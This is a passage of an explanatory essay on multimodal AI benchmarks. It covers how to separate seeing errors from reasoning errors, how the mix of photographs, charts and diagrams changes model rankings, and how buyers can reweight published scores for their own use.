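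For GPT-4o, this result is quite different from those on Mini-ARC and Bongard-LOGO, where researchers attributed more than four fifths of its errors to seeing. If natural images were easier to see, so that most of the remaining errors were in reasoning, the difference would fit the view that scores on photographs overstate models' abilities. However, the team chose the DiagVRIQ puzzles because their pictures could be described in words, which probably excluded many that are hard to see. GPT-4o solved 84.7% of the chosen puzzles but only about 61% of all the natural puzzles in the same three categories. If describing the pictures first made no difference, it solved only about a third of the puzzles that the team left out.

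### The same puzzle as a picture and as a table

Another approach is to give a model the same problem with and without a picture. *Do Vision-Language Models Truly Perform Vision Reasoning?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with CrossMath, a set of 250 arithmetic puzzles laid out like crosswords. A row might read 12 + □ = 50, and the column running down from that blank might read □ − 8 = □. The solver finds 38 from the row and then 30 from the column. Each puzzle comes as a picture, a text table and both together, and people checked that the versions contain the same information.

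Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus filled in every blank correctly in 92.8% of the puzzles given as tables, 12.4% of those given as pictures and 74.8% of those given as both. The model can clearly do the arithmetic. Unlike many Chartography tasks, these puzzles require no measuring, since the numbers are printed in the cells.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless argue that seeing isn't the main problem. They report that the models made very few errors when asked only to copy a picture into a table. This is their best argument, but they don't give the number of errors, and a model may misread more of the picture when it also has to solve the puzzle.

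They also argue that poor sight would affect all blanks equally, whereas accuracy falls with the number of steps a blank requires. Qwen3.5-27B, working from pictures, got 42.3% of the one-step blanks right and 5.9% of those that took four or more steps. But reading errors also accumulate over steps, because a misread number spoils every step that depends on it. If each step succeeded 42.3% of the time, four in a row would succeed 0.423⁴ = 3.2% of the time, which is not far from the actual 5.9%. The one-step score is stronger evidence, because a one-step blank needs only a single sum, and a model that gets most of these wrong is having trouble before any long chain of reasoning begins.

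Part of that trouble may be finding the right cells. Models did worse when the researchers removed the borders between cells, though the numbers were just as legible. The scoring may add to the problem, since it matches answers by their order in the grid. A model that overlooks one blank can have all its later answers marked wrong.

The training results suggest a mixture of causes. Xu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3.5-9B on pictures of 5,000 other puzzles, first on worked solutions and then with rewards for correct answers. Its share of fully solved pictures rose from 3.2% to 50.4%. They take this as further evidence that poor sight isn't the cause of the errors, because no training in logic could make up for numbers that the model can't see. But training on pictures can also teach a model to find and read the cells. The share of solved tables also rose, from 44.0% to 76.4%. The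 training contained no tables, so the model had also become better at solving the puzzles. Small models had often repeated their reasoning until they ran out of room to answer, and worked solutions would help with that in either format.

The results on puzzles given as both a picture and a table are the hardest to explain by errors in seeing. The table contained everything the model needed, yet adding the picture lowered Qwen3.5-Plus's score by 18 points. With the picture present, the model seems to have abandoned a method that worked. All the models in these comparisons belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so other companies' models may behave differently.

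### Between reading and reasoning

Models don't always lose this much accuracy when a problem is presented as a picture. *VisTIRA* (2026) gave models ordinary written maths problems both as text and as pictures of the text. GPT-5 solved 79.9% of the problems as text and 73.9% as pictures, while the small Qwen3-VL-4B lost only about one percentage point. A written problem can be read line by line, but a CrossMath puzzle requires keeping track of which numbers share a row or column. Charts and circuit diagrams are closer to CrossMath in this respect.

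Models can also lose more on reasoning than on perception. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) compared questions in plain text with the same questions drawn as images. Ovis2.5-9B lost 1.0 point on perception questions, 9.4 on reasoning and 15.7 on knowledge. Misreading alone should have produced more similar losses, unless the harder questions were also longer or more sensitive to a single misread word. *TokenSwap* (2026) found that when images replace parts of a text, models that reason before answering lose about 10 points on average, while other models often lose more than 15. Writing out the problem may let a model put the picture into words first.

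*Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) adds the condition that these comparisons need. The model solves a problem from the original text, from the picture, and from the text that it has itself extracted from the picture. Suppose it scores 90% on the original, 87% on its own extract and 75% on the picture. Misreading then accounts for 3 points, and the other 12 are lost because the model reasons less well from a picture that it can read. (These numbers are invented.)

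The same test would show what goes wrong in CrossMath. If Qwen3.5-Plus copied each picture into a table and then solved its own table almost as well as the original one, most of its 80-point gap would come from failing to convert what it can see into a form it can reason with. A user could then recover much of the loss by asking for the table first. That wouldn't help with a dense wiring diagram if the model misses connections while copying, as GPT-5.6 still does.

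## How the mix of pictures changes what a score means

Benchmarks that contain several kinds of picture usually produce one overall score. If aₖ is a model's accuracy on pictures of kind k, and wₖ is the share of questions about that kind, the overall score is a weighted average,

S = Σₖ wₖ aₖ,

where the shares add up to 1. The accuracies depend on the model, but the shares depend on whoever built the benchmark. Two benchmarks with equally good questions can therefore put the same models in a different order.

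### Three models, three possible winners

VRIQ is a convenient example because Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues report separate scores for abstract and natural puzzles. If natural puzzles make up a share w of a test, the overall scores are

Gemini 3.1 Pro: 41.3 + 36.9w
Claude Opus 5: 47.0 + 29.6w
GPT-5.6 Sol: 70.9 − 3.9w

| Share of natural puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | Claude Opus 5 (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
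|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 47.0 | 70.9 |
| 43%, as in VRIQ | 57.3 | 59.8 | 69.2 |
| 75% | 69.0 | 69.2 | 68.0 |
| 90% | 74.5 | 73.6 | 67.4 |
| All | 78.2 | 76.6 | 67.0 |

Sol is 29.6 points ahead of Gemini on abstract puzzles and 11.2 points behind on natural ones, so the two models tie at

w = 29.6 / (29.6 + 11.2) = 0.73.

Gemini beats Sol only if natural puzzles make up more than about 73% of the test. When Opus 5 is included, Sol comes first below 71%, Opus between 71% and 78%, and Gemini above 78%. These changes in rank come only from the mix of puzzles, since the models' abilities are the same in every row of the table.

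Opus's win matters little, since Opus is never more than half a point ahead of the next model there. The swap between Gemini and Sol is better supported. Gemini's lead on natural puzzles has a margin of error of roughly 5 points, and Sol's lead on abstract puzzles is far larger than any plausible error.

The exact tipping point is less certain. It falls from 73% to 68% if Sol runs at medium reasoning effort instead of high, and it rises to 92% if the test leaves out figure rotation, where Sol did unusually badly on natural pictures. The mix of tasks can therefore matter as much as the mix of pictures.

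Changing the mix of pictures can reverse the order of two models only if each is better on one of the two kinds. A model that is better on both stays ahead in any mix, though the size of its lead may change.

### What general benchmarks contain

To know what a general score measures, a reader needs the share of each type of picture in the benchmark, and benchmark papers don't always give it. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of university-level questions from exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, has one of the more detailed breakdowns. Its Chinese counterpart, *CMMMU* (2024), also counts its pictures by type, as does *MM-BRIGHT* (2026), which tests whether systems can find documents relevant to a question with a picture.

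| Benchmark | Published make-up |
|---|---|
| VQA v2 | photographs only |
| MMMU, 10,500 test questions | 3,184 diagrams, 2,267 tables, 840 charts, 770 photographs, 453 paintings |
| CMMMU | 3,180 sketches, 2,480 tables, 1,680 photographs, 851 charts |
| MM-BRIGHT, 1,585 pictures | 27.2% photographs, 17.1% diagrams, 16.1% charts, 13.9% screenshots |
| MMBench, 3,217 questions | counts by ability and source, not by picture type |

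Only about 7% of MMMU's questions use photographs and 30% use diagrams, although one picture can belong to several types. A model therefore can't get a high MMMU score mainly by doing well on photographs. CMMMU has about two photographs for every chart, while MMMU has slightly fewer photographs than charts, so the mix of pictures can differ a good deal even between benchmarks with the same purpose.

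*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) is a general test of 20 abilities, such as locating objects and social reasoning, with at least 125 questions for each. About 80% of the questions came from the internet, and 5.6% use COCO photographs. The internet also has many charts, so these figures don't give the share of photographs. A model's score is close to an equally weighted average over the abilities, but how much each kind of picture counts toward it is unknown.

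MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU. The first step in building it was to remove questions that language models could answer from the text alone. This filter probably removed more questions about some kinds of picture than others, so the share of each kind in MMMU isn't a safe guide to its share in MMMU-Pro.

The share of each kind of picture in a test can make a large difference to a score. GPT-4V, a model from 2023, got 64.2% on MMMU's photographs and 46.8% on its diagrams. On a test with only these two kinds, in the same proportion as in MMMU, it would score about 50%, and with the proportions reversed, about 61%.

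Photographs may not explain the whole 17-point difference. Yue and colleagues point out that the pictures in art and humanities tend to be more natural, but that the questions there also need less reasoning. The humanities questions were also easier to answer without pictures. GPT-4 scored 53.0% on them without pictures and 30.6% on the science questions, while GPT-4V, with the pictures, scored 76.3% and 48.4%. Most of the difference between the two subject areas was therefore present without pictures. In literature, GPT-4 scored 82.1% without pictures, 7 points less than GPT-4V with them.

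### Benchmarks that rise and fall together

Another way to find out what a benchmark measures is to see which other benchmarks its scores correlate with. In *Cambrian-1*, Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024) trained models with 23 vision encoders and compared their scores on common benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, which looks for a few patterns that account for most of the differences between scores. The benchmarks formed four rough groups: general questions, knowledge, charts and text, and a "vision-centric" group that covers skills such as counting objects and judging their positions.

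Charts and general photographs fell into different groups, which fits the idea that they require different skills. But these models differed mainly in their encoders, so the groups show which scores change in the same way when the encoder changes. They may not show how well one score predicts another when the language model and training data also differ.

Tong and colleagues found that MMMU scores had little relation to scores on the other benchmarks, and they put MMMU in the knowledge group because of its questions, not its correlations. Yet across the 22 quite different models tested on HumanEval-V, MMMU scores predicted the ranking on diagram tasks fairly well. The correlations in Tong and colleagues' study may have been weak because changing the encoder affected MMMU scores so little that the remaining differences were mostly noise.

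Their test without pictures supports this explanation and shows that both photographs and diagrams allowed shortcuts. On ScienceQA, MMMU, MathVista and AI2D, the average gap between scores with and without pictures was under 5%. On TextVQA and GQA, two benchmarks made of photographs, models scored nearly 40 points above random guessing without seeing the pictures.

A gap of under 5% between scores with and without pictures can also mean that a model is bad at using the pictures. GPT-4V had scored 55.7% on MMMU, against 33.8% for GPT-4 without pictures, so the pictures contained plenty of information that the smaller models in *Cambrian-1* failed to use.

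A later study by some of the same researchers found that guessing without the pictures had improved too. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, asked GPT-4o the multiple-choice questions in MMMU's validation set without the pictures. It answered 52.3% correctly. GPT-4V had scored 56.8% with the pictures on nearly the same questions. Better language models may therefore account for much of a 20-point rise on MMMU.

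Brown and colleagues also looked for patterns that a model could learn from the test itself. They split each benchmark into five parts. For each part, they trained a text-only model on the questions and answers in the other four, then tested it on that part. On MMMU, the training hardly helped, so GPT-4o's guesses probably came from general knowledge. On CV-Bench, the training raised the score from 47.3% to 60.3%.

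Tong and colleagues built CV-Bench to test vision properly, using photographs from existing collections and questions written from templates. Some questions ask which of two objects is closer. Books were the right answer in 60 of the 64 cases when they were an option, and a bookcase was right in none of 42. A blank-image test would have missed most of this pattern before the model was trained on questions from the same templates. A low score without pictures is therefore reassuring only if developers haven't trained their models on such questions.

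The four groups are still in use, with small changes. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) sorts its 16 visual benchmarks in much the same way. *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders* (2025) averages the benchmarks in each group with equal weight, so a benchmark with 300 questions can count as much as one with 10,000. It also groups TextVQA, which uses photographs containing text, with ChartQA. A model that gets better at reading shop signs can therefore raise its "OCR & Chart" score without getting better at reading charts.

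Averages over many benchmarks also contain hidden weights. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) warns that an ability tested by several benchmarks gets extra weight. For example, adding a third set of everyday photographs to an average of two photograph sets and one chart set would lower the weight of charts from a third to a quarter.

### How much one score predicts another

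*DatBench* (2026), from the data company DatologyAI, repeated the comparison with newer models, all with 1 to 10 billion parameters. It sorted 33 datasets into nine abilities and compared the average scores of 26 models. Scores on charts and on general questions had a correlation of 0.90. This seems to contradict the separate groups in *Cambrian-1* and suggests that general scores could predict chart scores.

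But *DatBench* counts MMMU-Pro, MMBench and VQA v2 as "general", and only VQA v2 consists entirely of photographs. MMMU-Pro comes from a benchmark made mostly of diagrams, tables and other non-photographs. The high correlation may therefore show only that scores on a mix of image types predict scores on charts.

*DatBench* also describes a trade-off between reasoning and perception, based partly on a correlation of −0.19 between maths and spatial reasoning. This is weak evidence, because with 26 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.54 to 0.21. Some models did score unevenly across the two skills. R-4B, for example, had the best maths score (43.4%) and the worst spatial reasoning score (11.4%).

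The paper discarded over 70% of the general questions because models could answer them without the picture. But a free-answer question was discarded if even one of 27 models got it right, so any single model may have answered far fewer than 70%. The average difference that pictures made to scores is more useful, and it ranged from 13.0 points on maths to 60.2 on counting.

Correlations between scores are often high because some models are better at almost everything. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that one number per model predicts most benchmark scores well, with exceptions for models that specialise. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared 45 models on different document tasks and found an average correlation between tasks of 0.66, which fell to 0.09 after the researchers removed the effect of each model's general ability.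 If two models are equally good overall, the one that does better on one task is hardly more likely to do better on another.

The mix of pictures matters most near the top of a leaderboard. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (2025) found that scores for the different abilities MMBench tests were more closely correlated among the 50 weakest models than among the 50 strongest. Weak models do badly on everything, so almost any mix will rank them below strong ones. Someone choosing between Gemini and Sol is comparing two strong models with different strengths, so the share of each kind of picture can decide which scores higher.

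### Whether the bias has reversed

The complaint about photographs dates from a time when they dominated the tests. Some developers now publish mostly scores on other kinds of picture. In the multimodal section of its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Opus 5 without tools | Opus 5 with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | read specialised charts | 29.6% | 83.0% |
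| BenchCAD | write code that rebuilds an industrial part from rendered views | 0.366 | 0.821 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | operate a computer by mouse and keyboard | – | 70.6% |
| GDP.pdf | answer professional questions about long documents | 83.4% | 85.5% |

(The BenchCAD score measures how far the rebuilt part overlaps with the original, and 1 is a perfect match.)

None of the four is a test of photographs. The rendered views in BenchCAD show solid objects, so they are closer to natural images than to charts, but they have none of the clutter or bad lighting of a real scene. Anthropic chose the tests to reflect professional use, which is a sensible reason. OpenAI has also published scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on BenchCAD and OSWorld 2.0, which shows that both companies are interested in such tasks but doesn't show that OpenAI has stopped testing photographs.

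A buyer who wants a model to count parts on a conveyor belt would learn very little from these four scores. Claude Fable 5, for example, came tenth when Roboflow tested it on 67 tasks that Roboflow describes as built from real-world imagery (*Claude Fable 5 for Vision*, 2026). Anthropic had called the model the new state of the art for vision tasks, giving as examples reading numbers off scientific figures and rebuilding a web app from screenshots.

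| Roboflow's tasks | Passed by Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Understanding objects | 14 of 14 |
| Spatial understanding | 15 of 19 |
| Detecting defects | 11 of 15 |
| Understanding documents | 7 of 9 |
| Counting objects | 3 of 10 |
| All | 50 of 67 |

The score of 50 out of 67 is 74.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 84%. For the 10 counting tasks, the interval runs from 11% to 60%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored much higher on the same tasks, passing 7, but its interval starts at 40%, so the two intervals overlap.

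Even the overall difference of six tasks between Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash could be luck. Both models did the same tasks, so the only evidence of a difference between them comes from tasks that one passed and the other failed. If Gemini passed 8 tasks that Fable 5 failed, and Fable 5 passed 2 that Gemini failed, two equally good models would show a gap at least that large by chance about 11% of the time.

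Roboflow also sells object-detection software, and its article recommends the company's own detector for counting. Roboflow chose the tasks and has an interest in showing that general models count badly, though the result may still be right. The test is too small to show that Fable 5 is worse with photographs than its rivals. It does show that a claim to be "state of the art in vision" can be based on results with charts and screenshots, as it once could be on results with photographs.

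Whether the bias has reversed therefore depends on whose tests one looks at. Anthropic's card now focuses heavily on charts, screens and documents, while academic averages still include several sets of photographs. A reversal in reporting also doesn't mean that models' abilities have reversed, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 5 still did far better on VRIQ's natural puzzles than on its abstract ones.

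### Does the test measure what its name says?

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the ability people think it measures. A maths exam written in difficult English partly measures reading, so a low mark may not mean that a pupil is weak at maths. Similarly, MMMU partly measures knowledge of university subjects, and TextVQA partly measures how well a model guesses the usual wording of signs.

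A common way to study this is to look for a hidden ability, or factor, behind a set of scores. In the simplest version, model i's score on benchmark j is

xᵢⱼ = λⱼ fᵢ + eᵢⱼ,

where fᵢ is the model's level of the hidden ability, λⱼ is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and eᵢⱼ is everything else. The scores are measured relative to the average model. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier attempts with language models. One explained the scores of 29 models by three factors, but the fit was poor by the usual standards of social science. The other found a general factor behind every benchmark, along with a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. Model size explained about 25% of the differences in the general factor.

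Such a factor shows that scores move together but doesn't explain why. If larger models do better on both photographs and charts, the two scores will correlate even if reading a chart takes skills that no photograph question tests. A developer could then train a model on more photographs, raise its photograph score, and wrongly conclude from the correlation that its chart reading had improved too. Experiments that change only one thing, such as the training data or the picture, are therefore better evidence than correlations.

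### Carrying a score to a new use

Before using a published score to choose a model, a buyer needs the accuracy on each kind of picture and an estimate of how often each kind will come up. Suppose an engineering firm expects 60% of its questions to be about wiring diagrams, 30% about charts and 10% about site photographs. (The scores here are invented.)

| | Wiring diagrams | Charts | Photographs | Equal weights | The firm's weights |
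|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (%) | 60 | 85 | 90 | 78.3 | 70.5 |
| Model B (%) | 75 | 80 | 70 | 75.0 | 76.0 |

Model A has the higher score on the usual average, but model B does better for this firm. The firm may also want to give more weight to mistakes that do more harm. If a misread wiring diagram can start a fire and a misread photograph only wastes a few minutes, the case for model B is stronger.

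Three other things affect whether these numbers apply:

- **A blank-image baseline.** In *CHIMERA*, cues in the wording added about 15 points to the scores on diagrams. A firm's own staff will rarely write questions that contain the answer, so a score that depends on guessing will fall in use.
- **The tool condition.** Tools raised Opus 5's score by 53 points on Chartography but by only 2 on GDP.pdf, so a buyer can't apply one correction to every kind of picture.
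- **Results on held-out questions.** Scores on CharXiv fell by 9 to 12 points on Mercor's private version. Whether the cause was memorisation or harder questions, the public score was an unsafe guide to new charts.

### What the detail costs

A fine breakdown leaves few questions in each group, which makes each group's score less precise. For a score near 50%, the margin of error with n questions is about 98 / √n points. MMBench's 3,217 questions give a margin of less than 2 points overall, but the 125 questions for a single ability give almost 9. Splitting MMMU's 10,500 test questions by both its 30 picture types and its 30 subjects would leave about 12 per group on average, with a margin of nearly 30 points, too wide to be useful.

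Measuring scores on a few broad kinds of picture is much more practical. Estimating the score on one kind to within 5 points takes about 385 questions, so photographs, charts, diagrams and screenshots would need about 1,540 in total. Estimating each score to within 2.5 points would take four times as many.

A buyer can also reduce the number of questions needed by testing the most important kinds of picture most heavily. If the engineering firm tests 100 pictures of each kind, the difference between its two models has a margin of error of about 8 points, larger than model B's lead of 5.5. If it divides the same 300 questions into 180 on wiring diagrams, 90 on charts and 30 on photographs, the margin falls to about 7, which is still too large to be sure that model B is better. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows the margin further.

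According to *DatBench*, evaluation reportedly used nearly 20% of the computing budget for the later training of OLMo 3, an open language model. To reduce the computation, the paper keeps the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones, which makes testing 13 times faster on average. This can disadvantage models with uneven abilities, because the method gives the lowest priority to questions that weaker models answer correctly and stronger ones miss. Such questions may be faulty, but they may also test something the weaker models really do better.

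Other parts of the advice take less work. *MM-BRIGHT* used GPT-4o to sort its 1,585 pictures into types, and having people check a small sample would show how far to trust the labels. A blank-image test requires another run, but it avoids the thousands of visual tokens that a large picture can use. A run with tools can use more or less compute than one without. Private questions take the most work because experts have to write them, and publishing them would spoil the test.

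Benchmark builders can also avoid choosing the weights for everyone by publishing the result of every question. The Stanford AIMS Lab does this for CharXiv, with 37 older models and 5,000 questions. GPT-4o answered 77.0% of them correctly, although it had scored only 47.1% on the reasoning questions. Four fifths of the 5,000 are simpler descriptive questions, so its score on those must be

(77.0 − 0.2 × 47.1) / 0.8 = 84.5%.

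The 84.5% is the relevant score for someone who needs a model to read axis labels, and the 47.1% for someone who needs it to draw conclusions from a chart. With results for every question and a label for each picture's type, readers could also calculate separate scores for photographs, charts and diagrams.
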